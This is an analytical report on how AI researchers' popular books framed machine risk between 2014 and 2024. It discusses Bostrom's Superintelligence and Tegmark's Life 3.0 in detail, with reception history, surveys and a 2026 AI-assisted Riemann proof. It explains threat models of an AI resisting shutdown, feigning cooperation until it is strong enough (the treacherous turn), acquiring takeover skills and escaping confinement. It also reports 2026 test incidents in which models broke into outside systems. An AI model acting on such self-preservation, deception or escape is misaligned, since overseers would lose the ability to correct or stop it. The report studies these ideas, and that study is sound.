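# How AI researchers' popular books framed machine risk for general readers, 2014 to 2024

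## The books, their authors and how influence can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Warnings about such machines are older than the field. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI's risks to whole societies, begins its short history of these warnings with fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Warnings from scientists followed. Alan Turing gave one in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960, and in 1966 I. J. Good warned that a machine able to improve itself might do so fast enough to escape control.

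Between 2014 and 2024, people who study or build AI, along with a philosopher and a physicist, published warnings about the technology in trade books, which are written for general readers, unlike textbooks and research monographs. They disagreed about what to fear. Some expected machines to escape human control, while others thought it more urgent to examine software that was already turning people down for loans and jobs. A former head of Google in China expected the main harm to be to employment, and some of the later writers worried that governments would act too late. Eight of the twelve main books came out before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The other four came out afterwards, when readers might already have used such a system themselves.

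### The twelve books

| Year | Book | Author and occupation | Main danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A machine far more capable than people, which they cannot correct or stop |
| 2015 | *The Master Algorithm* | Pedro Domingos, computer scientist | Computers too stupid for the decisions they already make |
| 2016 | *Weapons of Math Destruction* | Cathy O'Neil, mathematician and data scientist | Secret scoring systems that hurt the poor |
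| 2017 | *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark, physicist | Very capable AI with goals unlike ours |
| 2018 | *AI Superpowers* | Kai-Fu Lee, AI researcher turned investor | Mass job loss and inequality |
| 2019 | *Rebooting AI* | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, computer scientist | Unreliable systems in jobs that need understanding |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Machines that pursue the wrong objective |
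| 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | Too much trust in brittle systems |
| 2023 | *The Coming Wave* | Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, with the writer Michael Bhaskar | Powerful technology that spreads faster than states can limit it |
| 2023 | *Unmasking AI* | Joy Buolamwini, computer scientist | Face analysis and other systems that fail people by race and sex |
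| 2024 | *Taming Silicon Valley* | Gary Marcus | AI companies that no law restrains |
| 2024 | *AI Snake Oil* | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | Products that cannot do what their sellers promise |

The list is meant to cover books by people who do AI research or have run an AI laboratory. O'Neil fits this rule most loosely, since she built predictive models for finance and internet companies but did not do research on AI as such. Bostrom and Tegmark fall outside it but are included because their books set the terms in which others argued. Meyer (2025), in *The Rhetoric of Non-Knowledge in Popularizations of Artificial Intelligence*, still uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Reviewers treated *Superintelligence* as a trade book, although it is dense and came from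 a university press. Air University Press, the publishing arm of the US Air Force's university, reviewed it as popular science alongside two commercial titles.

One of those two was *Our Final Invention* (2013) by James Barrat, a writer with no laboratory affiliation, who warned of superintelligent machines a year before Bostrom. This report uses Barrat's book only for comparison, along with Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which rests on interviews with researchers, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016). The comparison matters because readers expect a researcher to know the subject. In a later book, *Nexus*, which Meyer quotes, Harari admits to having no technical background in computer science but describes acquiring "the reputation of an AI expert", with access to scientists, entrepreneurs and world leaders. Since a historian could gain that reputation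 without a technical background, the success of a researcher's book is weak evidence that the author's expertise caused it.

### Four framings

To frame a problem is to present it so that one cause, one group of victims and one remedy stand out. Most research on framing goes back to a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. *Framing with facts*, a study of Swiss pesticide policy, describes this definition as the most influential one for work on how frames are communicated. Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a treatment, though a given text need not do all four.

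The cause a text gives for a problem tends to determine the remedy it recommends. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, applied Entman's scheme to 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports and to 91 research papers. The public texts traced harm from AI to historical and systemic forces, while the research papers traced it only to the dataset and so recommended technical reform.

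Four framings appear in the twelve books: misuse or faulty tools, job loss, loss of control, and regulation as the remedy. Misuse or faulty tools covers people who do harm with AI through malice or carelessness, or who rely on a system that does not work. Loss of control is the risk that capable systems pursue aims nobody intended and that people cannot then correct or stop them. Regulation as the remedy does not specify a risk, so an author can combine it with any of the other three. This is why Marcus appears twice in the table, once for the 2019 book with Davis, which is mostly about faulty tools, and once for the 2024 book, which is mostly about law.

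An invented case shows the difference. A supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants. The vendor built it from records of past employees, using length of service as the measure of a good hire. After two years, the chain discovers that the software ranks almost everyone with a career gap, including many mothers and carers, at the bottom, and that the people it favours stay longer but work no better.

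A writer who thinks in terms of faulty tools would say that the software could never predict who would do the job well. On this view, the vendor oversold it, the managers believed the vendor, and the rejected applicants were harmed. The remedy is to test such products and scrap those that fail.

Someone writing about job loss would look for the recruiters the chain dismissed when it brought in the software. They need retraining or an income, and it hardly matters to them that the software was bad, since they would have lost their jobs to a good product too.

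A writer on loss of control would be most interested that the software did exactly what its makers asked. Length of service was the wrong target, and nobody noticed for two years. The chain can switch off a ranking program, but it might not be able to switch off a far more capable system with an equally bad target, so the writer would call for work on how machines get their objectives.

A writer who puts regulation first would ask why a company could legally use an untested product on thousands of applicants, and would propose mandatory audits and a regulator with the power to fine.

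All four accounts can be true of the same supermarket. The writers disagree about which part of the story deserves attention and money, and more facts about the software might not settle the disagreement.

Other scholars divide the debate differently. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a scheme of four narratives in AI news: existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects), immediate societal risks, a balance of the two, and "effective accelerationism", the view that AI should develop faster. *Utopian or dystopian?* lists the risk categories that Chuan, Tsai and Chou used for American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. These are closer to the framings above and include misuse, embedded bias, loss of jobs and a "run-away train".

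Any such sorting involves judgement. In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently coded 30 Chilean headlines about AI. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 on what the problem was but only 0.67 on the proposed solution. Two readers have much more to disagree about in a whole book than in a headline.

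### What sales, lists and reviews can show

American sales figures usually come from BookScan, a service that records purchases at the till. Its owner, the market-research company Circana, estimates that it covers about 85% of trade print books sold in the United States. Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, notes that it excludes e-books, audiobooks, library sales, reading through subscription services, foreign sales, and copies that authors and publishers sell directly. BookScan figures therefore understate the total sales of a book that does well in audio or in translation.

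Outlets that report to BookScan sold 782.7 million print books in 2024, according to the trade magazine Publishers Weekly. The best-selling adult nonfiction title, James Clear's *Atomic Habits*, sold 982,000 copies. A book that sold 100,000 copies would have made up about one in every 7,800 sold. Publishers Weekly's *Print book sales rose slightly in 2025* reports a 0.3% rise to 762.4 million in 2025, but that total is lower than the earlier figure for 2024. Given this inconsistency, it is safer to put annual sales at roughly three quarters of a billion copies.

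Few books sell 100,000 copies. Friedman reproduces an analysis by Kristen McLean of BookScan, who looked at 45,571 new titles from ten large publishers over 52 weeks. Only 163 (0.4%) reached 100,000 copies, about 3% sold 20,000 or more, and two thirds sold fewer than 1,000. McLean was checking a claim from a 2022 antitrust trial that half of all new titles sell fewer than a dozen copies. Friedman had repeated the claim without a source, and it had spread widely online. In McLean's sample, 15% of titles sold fewer than a dozen copies.

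A bestseller list gives less information than a sales figure because it shows only rank. As Slate pointed out, a reader cannot tell from a book's position whether it sells 1,000 copies a week or a million. Rank also does not always reflect spontaneous demand. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, reports that the *New York Times* surveys tens of thousands of bookshops each week and keeps their identity secret, partly because authors try to game the result. Some hire firms to buy their books in bulk, and since 1995 the newspaper has printed a dagger beside titles when it detects this. The list also partly causes the popularity it is supposed to record. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told Horowitz-Ghazi that a place on the list brings further sales.

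Translations show that foreign publishers expected to find buyers. Meyer, citing Wikipedia, gives a count of 40 translations for *Homo Deus*, which is some indication of reach but not of how many people finished the book in any of those languages. A review is better evidence of content because it records how at least one attentive person understood the argument, but editors choose what to review, and reviewers are not typical readers. Jacket endorsements mostly identify people who were willing to help, often because they already agreed.

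Recommendation lists have a similar weakness and also go out of date. As of November 2026, two philosophers' selections on the Five Books page *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books* include O'Neil and Russell. The site's five picks for 2026, which it obtained by asking ChatGPT, include none of the twelve books.

### Four links in a claim of influence

To say that a book shaped what people expected of AI is to make four claims at once:

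1. People read the book.
2. Other people repeated its argument.
3. Beliefs moved in the direction of the argument.
4. The book caused the movement.

People do not always read the books they buy, or even those they are given and asked to read. In 2007 the University of Pennsylvania mailed Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a critical account of the American food industry, to its roughly 2,000 incoming students and asked them to read it before term. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Reading a book can change your mind*, surveyed 320 of these students who were taking a psychology course and found that 53.6% had read all or most of the book. The share among buyers of popular AI books is unknown. The number of readers may also matter less than who they are, because a reader who edits a newspaper or drafts a bill can carry an argument to people who never open the book.

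Any effect on the wider public therefore depends on other people repeating a book's claims. Part of this repetition is media uptake, the extent to which news outlets repeat, review or argue with those claims. A book can get much more media attention than its sales would suggest. Friedman gives the example of Lindy West's memoir, which sold 1,800 print copies in its first week amid heavy press attention.

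Repetition is easy to trace when a writer names the source, as when *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites *Human Compatible* for the claim that machines with a wrong objective will resist attempts to switch them off. Unattributed ideas are much harder to trace because they may predate the book. Wiener was already worried in 1960 about whether the purpose people put into a machine would match what they wanted, so a politician who expresses a similar concern may not have got it from Russell.

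The Pennsylvania study also measured changes of belief. The new students averaged 5.41 on a ten-point scale of agreement with views like Pollan's, against 4.30 for older students on the same course who had not been asked to read the book. A year later, the class that had received the book averaged 4.62 and everyone else on the course averaged 4.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opposition to corn subsidies and the belief that American food was getting worse did persist somewhat. Hormes and colleagues suggest that these beliefs lasted because they were new to the students and did not require anyone to eat differently.

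By that reasoning, a belief about superintelligence might last a fairly long time, since it was new to most readers in 2014 and had no bearing on their habits. But readers of these books soon came across rival books, and a review of long-term studies cited by Bucchi and colleagues found that how long a news frame's effect lasts depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames.

Causation is the hardest part of influence to establish. The Pennsylvania researchers did not assign the book at random, and the students who received it also had a lecture and group discussions about it, so the effect of reading cannot be separated from the effect of the campus events. A survey experiment avoids this problem by showing randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers afterwards, but the texts are short. Hormes and colleagues observe that studies of attitude change typically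 use a few pages, or recordings lasting seconds or minutes. Findings from such studies may not apply to someone who spends a fortnight reading a 400-page book.

Measuring influence on governments requires yet another kind of evidence. *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026) distinguishes frames, which belong to communication, from "imaginaries", which are visions of the future that states and companies back with money and institutions. A minister who borrows an author's phrase has adopted a frame. Researchers need to check that government's records to find out whether the budget or the law then changed, and whether it would have changed anyway.

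ChatGPT also makes the influence of the later books harder to measure. Of the 1,466 Chilean news stories about AI that Bucchi and colleagues collected, from periods beginning between 2000 and 2014 and ending in October 2024, 69% came from the last two years. *The Coming Wave* and *Unmasking AI* both came out in the middle of those two years. Someone whose opinion of AI changed in the autumn of 2023 had very likely heard of ChatGPT and very likely hadn't read either book.

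## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): machines beyond human control

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. *Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of a survey of existential risks, which also had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter grew until he moved it into its own file, as Khatchadourian reports in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September.

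Few of the book's ideas were new. Since 1996 Bostrom had belonged to an online circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and some of them had been discussing thinking machines for years. Khatchadourian describes his contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to this untidy thinking. Bostrom also hedged more than most summaries of the book suggest. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes in a passage quoted in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), and he adds in an endnote that he does not know which ones.

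### The argument

Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence. Programmers might write an AI. Scientists might scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it as software, which he calls whole brain emulation. People might also breed or engineer cleverer humans, connect brains to computers, or link many minds through better networks and institutions. He expects AI to get there first and thinks the biological routes are slower and more limited. The number of routes matters to his argument because an obstacle on one would not block the others.

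The next step is the intelligence explosion, an idea Bostrom took from I. J. Good. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In Bostrom's account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the next improvement. The effort grows slowly while people supply it, but once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. The growth rate is then dI/dt = cI/R, where I is intelligence, R is recalcitrance and c is a constant.

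The outcome now depends on R. The table compares three systems that each took six months to double in intelligence the first time (k is another constant).

| Difficulty of the next improvement | Equation | Intelligence after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (R = k) | dI/dt = cI/k | About 1,000 times the starting level |
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = k/I) | dI/dt = cI²/k | No answer: the equation reaches infinity after one year |
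| Rises in step with intelligence (R = kI) | dI/dt = c/k | 11 times the starting level |

Bostrom works through the first two cases. He does not believe in infinite intelligence, so he takes the second to mean that growth would be extremely fast until it reached some physical limit. The third case follows from the same equation but produces no explosion. Nobody had measured R in 2014, so Bostrom argued indirectly. One of his reasons for expecting a sudden jump is that the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical. Researchers might work for decades to reach the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, then pass through the whole human range before anyone became alarmed.

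Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes of a graph, so a system's position on one axis gives no information about its position on the other. A superintelligence might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that a machine's goals will conflict with ours, although some later summaries treat it that way.

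Bostrom supports this with a real program, Eurisko, which taught itself a naval war game in 1981. After 10,000 practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and won a national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Its goal did not refer to sailors, so it used these tactics without any intent to sacrifice them.

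Although final goals could vary without limit, Bostrom thinks that capable systems would converge on similar means. He calls these means instrumental goals and names five:

- self-preservation, since a system that no longer exists cannot make paperclips
- keeping its final goal unchanged, since a future version with another goal would make fewer of them
- improving its own intelligence
- better technology
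- more resources, including matter, energy and money

None of these requires malice or fear. If switching the machine off would reduce the number of paperclips, the machine has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Bostrom infers that most final goals would be dangerous to people in the way if a sufficiently powerful system pursued them.

A first failure might be final because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. While a system with the wrong goal is weak, it does best by cooperating and passing its tests, since its makers would correct or delete it if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough to resist them, cooperation no longer serves its goal. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the book, lists six skills that Bostrom thinks would help such a machine take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money.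 A system with strong ability in AI research might be able to acquire the rest. With a long enough lead, it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no rival could stop it.

Engineers usually learn from accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer fixes the other aircraft. Bostrom argues that people would not be able to correct a superintelligence this way. His argument depends heavily on how fast AI advances. If progress took decades, there would be many systems of middling ability, researchers could learn from the ones that failed, and no single project would be likely to get far ahead of the others.

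Bostrom uses "the control problem" to mean the task of making a superintelligence do what people want, and he worries that solving it will take longer than building the machine. He considers ways to limit what a system can do, such as isolating it from the internet, and ways to shape its goals. Stuart Russell later proposed a technical remedy based on shaping goals. Bostrom also considers an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, but he is unsure that it would be safer, telling Khatchadourian that "there might be agent-like processes within it."

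### Sparrows and gorillas

Bostrom opens with a fable that gives readers the gist of his argument without requiring them to follow its steps. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick to help build their nests and protect them. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, suggests that they first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

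The fable is mainly about doing work in the right order. The sparrows' mistake is to treat taming as a detail they can work out once they have an owl, when they would have little time to study it. Bostrom does not fault them for wanting an owl, and he is not against superintelligence.

The jacket text of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's position with that of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. Humanity's survival could depend on a more intelligent machine in the same way, though the text adds that "we get to make the first move". People have harmed gorillas mostly without setting out to, while seeking land and timber, much as Bostrom's machine would seek matter and energy.

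The owl fable and the gorilla comparison also bring in ideas that the argument does not need. Owls evolved to eat small animals, so a reader may conclude that a superintelligence would be predatory by nature. The gorilla comparison may suggest that people have no say in how a superintelligence is made, since gorillas had no part in making people, but engineers choose what to build and how to train it. Software's lack of predatory instincts is a valid objection to the fable, but not to the book's reasoning about instrumental goals.

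### The machine that settles the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, become rarer as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have good formulas for estimating how many primes there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in the best of these estimates stays about as small as possible.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The problem is hard, and more computing power would improve the AI's chances, so it acquires computers, then the materials and energy to build more. It has no reason to stop at any particular amount, so it converts the Earth into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Before doing so, it kills the people who asked the question, because they would object and might switch it off. Their bodies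 also contain usable atoms. Finding a proof need not end the process, because there would always be a tiny chance of an error, and the AI has no other goal to use the resources for.

The scenario is older than the book. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short reference entry in which the machine uses up the whole solar system, says the idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The scenario appeals because the request sounds harmless, and nobody in the story wants power or makes a weapon.

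On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. The volunteers ran the logic checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them.

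The work bore little resemblance to Bostrom's story. Anthropic had set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Claude failed, but it found a new result on a related question and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. In a statement on the successful proof, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes a collaboration in which he brought together two ideas and found a promising setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

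Claude helped a mathematician settle the Riemann hypothesis without causing a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence against Bostrom's argument. He chose the problem as an example of an innocent goal and never predicted that the proof would need a planet's worth of hardware. His scenario requires a system that pursues one final goal without limit and can overpower anyone who interferes. Claude was working on a task that people could stop, and nobody has shown that it had such a goal or such power. The incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests are more relevant to whether a model will respect limits.

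The proof is better evidence about timing. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a resolution in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many had probably not updated their answers, but even a generous correction would not bring the forecast to 2026. Bostrom's warning that machines might pass the best human experts with little notice looks stronger in mathematics than it did in 2014.

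People who had worried about AI for years drew opposite conclusions about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work Bostrom drew on, had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. That would start an intelligence explosion. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that progress will be fast but is more reassured about safety. Snider considers it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before broad independence in the real world, because people could use it to work on safety while the systems still depend on them. The two disagree about how soon skill in research will bring the rest of Bostrom's six skills. Yudkowsky expects this to happen soon, while Snider's optimism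 requires a delay long enough to be useful.

### Reviews, sales and famous readers

The *New York Times* ranked the book 17th on its science list for August 2014. Because this was a specialist list, the book could have ranked there with fairly modest sales. Khatchadourian calls it a *Times* bestseller, and Ough calls it "a wild success" in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a later account of Bostrom's institute, but neither says how many copies it sold.

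British reviewers took the book seriously, though some complained about the prose. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* found parts of it opaque but thought Bostrom had shown that society should start considering how to give future machines good values. In the *Guardian*, Caspar Henderson objected that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that researchers had held similar hopes since the 1960s and been disappointed. He still thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The *Economist* described much of the book as speculation built on plausible conjecture but still considered it valuable. Tom Chivers of the *Telegraph* found it hard to read but worth the effort. All four reviewers relayed the book's concern that machines could escape human control, but none told readers to expect a catastrophe soon.

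Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in early August 2014 and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said at a conference in China in March 2015 that he would highly recommend the book. He asked of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that the book was the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI.

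The *Financial Times* and *Guardian* reviewed the book in July, before Musk's tweet, so serious newspapers had noticed it without his help. The news stories came after the tweet. On 4 August the American broadcaster CBS ran a headline about Musk and nuclear weapons that did not mention Bostrom, and the next day the London *Times* reported that AI "may wipe out the human race". It seems fair to attribute the news stories, though not the reviews, to Musk. The *New York Times* ranking covers the month of the tweet, so we cannot tell from it how the book would have sold without him.

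The book's famous readers did not necessarily get their worries from Bostrom. Musk had talked about dangerous AI on American television in June, before the book came out. The physicist Stephen Hawking had published a similar warning in the *Independent* on 1 May 2014, with Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, although Khatchadourian writes that Hawking "echoed" the book's warning. The book gave such people a long, careful argument by an Oxford professor that they could recommend to others.

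After the book drew attention, Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million went to Bostrom's institute. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The donation is a more concrete result than a headline, but it shows the book's influence on one very rich reader and is little evidence of its influence on the public.

### Objections from AI researchers

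Musk, Gates and Altman were not AI researchers, and many AI researchers thought Bostrom's warnings were a waste of time. One told reporters that he did not worry about hostile machines for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, who worked at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought AI was "eons away".

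These remarks are mostly about when superintelligence might arrive, as was the more considered objection of Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni accepted that the field would one day face deep philosophical questions, but thought superintelligence too remote for anyone to study them productively. Russell answered such doubts with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is close, but not that any particular breakthrough is close, since many expected breakthroughs never came.

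Khatchadourian found a more recent case in Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who predicted in October 2014 that machines would need at least 20 more years to describe the content of a picture. A month later Google announced a system that captioned photographs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such systems, said in 2015 that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He dropped that estimate in 2023 and began to warn about the technology himself.

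Bostrom tried to replace single opinions with a survey, and he included the results in the book. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 replies, including 29 from the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The most-cited researchers put the 50% date at 2050. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30.

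Etzioni thought that this sample leaned towards people who already took an interest in the subject. In 2016 he put a question of his own to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honour for senior researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied:

| Answer | Share of replies |
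|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, not whether they considered it a threat. Bostrom does not claim that superintelligence is imminent, so a researcher could expect it in 40 years and still agree with him that the control problem needs work now.

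The numbers support them. Three quarters of the fellows thought superintelligence would come eventually. Someone who shared the median view in Bostrom's own survey, with human-level machines in 2040 and only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of that, would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, so the two surveys hardly disagree. Etzioni was right that the fellows saw no emergency and that many newspaper readers had probably formed a different impression, but his headline claimed more than his survey question could establish.

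Goertzel (2015), in an article also titled *Superintelligence*, doubted that a highly intelligent system would behave like a maximiser of one fixed goal. Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build human-level AI, thought that intelligence developed in open-ended ways through contact with its surroundings. He also disliked the book's politics, which he read as favouring heavy regulation and perhaps restricting advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. Bostrom can reply that his thesis requires only that a single-minded superintelligence is possible. That reply defends the thesis but weakens the warning, because showing that such a machine is possible does not show that any actual method of building AI is likely to produce it.

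### Ten years later

Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) appeared after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the worry had become respectable. The reviewer credits Bostrom's book, more than any other, with moving AI safety "from 'silly' to 'serious'", but is unpersuaded by it. The reviewer argues that software has no desires and that words like "goal" tempt programmers to see a mind where there is only code. ChatGPT, in the reviewer's description, is a "zombie librarian", useful and harmless. The review also wrongly describes oracles as a path to superintelligence, when in the book they are a type of system that people might choose to build.

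Quillette's reviewer concedes that Bostrom's machine could do its damage without any feelings, but asks how something without feelings could value novelty or make genuine creative discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong answer, because Claude contributed ideas that astonished a specialist in the field, whether or not it feels anything.

The reviewer's better point is that "a lot has to go consistently and infallibly wrong" for Bostrom's catastrophe to happen. If the argument had five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. Readers who find each step plausible may overestimate how likely the conclusion is. But a one-in-three chance of extinction would justify a great deal of alarm, and the steps are not in fact independent, since a very fast intelligence explosion would also make a decisive advantage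 more likely.

In his next book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and share its benefits, and that machines do every job better than people can. He asks what would then make a life worth living. Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem, because people could still study, exercise or bring up children. But with sufficiently advanced technology, a pill might replace exercise and a robot might be the better parent, so even these efforts would seem pointless unless people valued them for their own sake.

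Bostrom had voiced hopes for machine intelligence long before *Deep Utopia*. In 2015 he told an audience of AI researchers at the Royal Society that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. He explained to Khatchadourian that he wrote more about risks because describing the pitfalls was more useful than working out how to furnish "the great palace a thousand years from now". *Deep Utopia*, which does consider that distant future, came out in March 2024, a few weeks before the Future of Humanity Institute closed after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

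## Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 (2017): a choice among futures

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied the early universe before he turned to AI. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. His book *Life 3.0*, which Knopf published in August 2017, repeats much of Bostrom's argument about superintelligence in simpler language. Bostrom had concentrated on one kind of catastrophe and how to prevent it, but Tegmark describes twelve possible futures, several of them pleasant, and asks readers which they would choose.

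### Three stages of life

The title comes from Tegmark's classification of living things by how far they can redesign themselves. In *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an extract from the book, he defines life as any process that can keep its complexity and copy itself, which could include machines. He uses "hardware" for a creature's body and "software" for the knowledge and skill it uses to decide what to do.

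| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example | Arrival on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 | Evolved | Evolved | Bacteria | About 4 billion years ago |
| Life 2.0 | Evolved | Largely designed, through learning | People | About 100,000 years ago |
| Life 3.0 | Designed | Designed | None yet | Perhaps this century |

Many bacteria find sugar by changing direction when it gets scarcer. This rule is fixed in their DNA, and only mutation over generations can alter it. A girl who learns that she is allergic to peanuts stops eating them at once. Tegmark estimates that the connections in his brain can store about 100,000 times as much information as the DNA he was born with, so most of what a person knows has to come from learning. But people can change their bodies only in minor ways, such as with artificial knees and pacemakers, a limit that Life 3.0 would not have.

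This scheme presents intelligent machines as the next stage of life, whereas most people would see them as tools. Leonardo Impett objects to it in *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile review for the *New Left Review*, arguing that Tegmark has modelled the brain on present-day computers, which keep hardware and software separate. The criticism is fair, since learning physically changes a brain. Impett also writes that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. That doubt is less convincing now that ChatGPT has learned to answer questions on most subjects largely from text.

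### The Omega Team

Tegmark (2017) opens with a short story in which the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, have built an AI named Prometheus. It is worse than people at many things, but they have trained it hard at programming other AI systems. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall it has reached its tenth version.

The Omegas put Prometheus to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a real website that pays people small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings. They earn more than two dollars for each dollar they spend on rented computers. Their money doubles every eight hours until they are earning about a million dollars a day and risk attracting attention.

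The Omegas carefully confine Prometheus. It has no internet connection, and its transcription software runs inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. The software receives one recording and produces one transcript, and the Omegas' system then erases the memory. A security specialist talks the team out of selling computer games, because a game needs full access to the player's machine and might give Prometheus a way out. They sell animated films instead, and within three months they are earning more than $100 million a day. Real developers have been less strict. The AI models that broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026 had a route to the internet.

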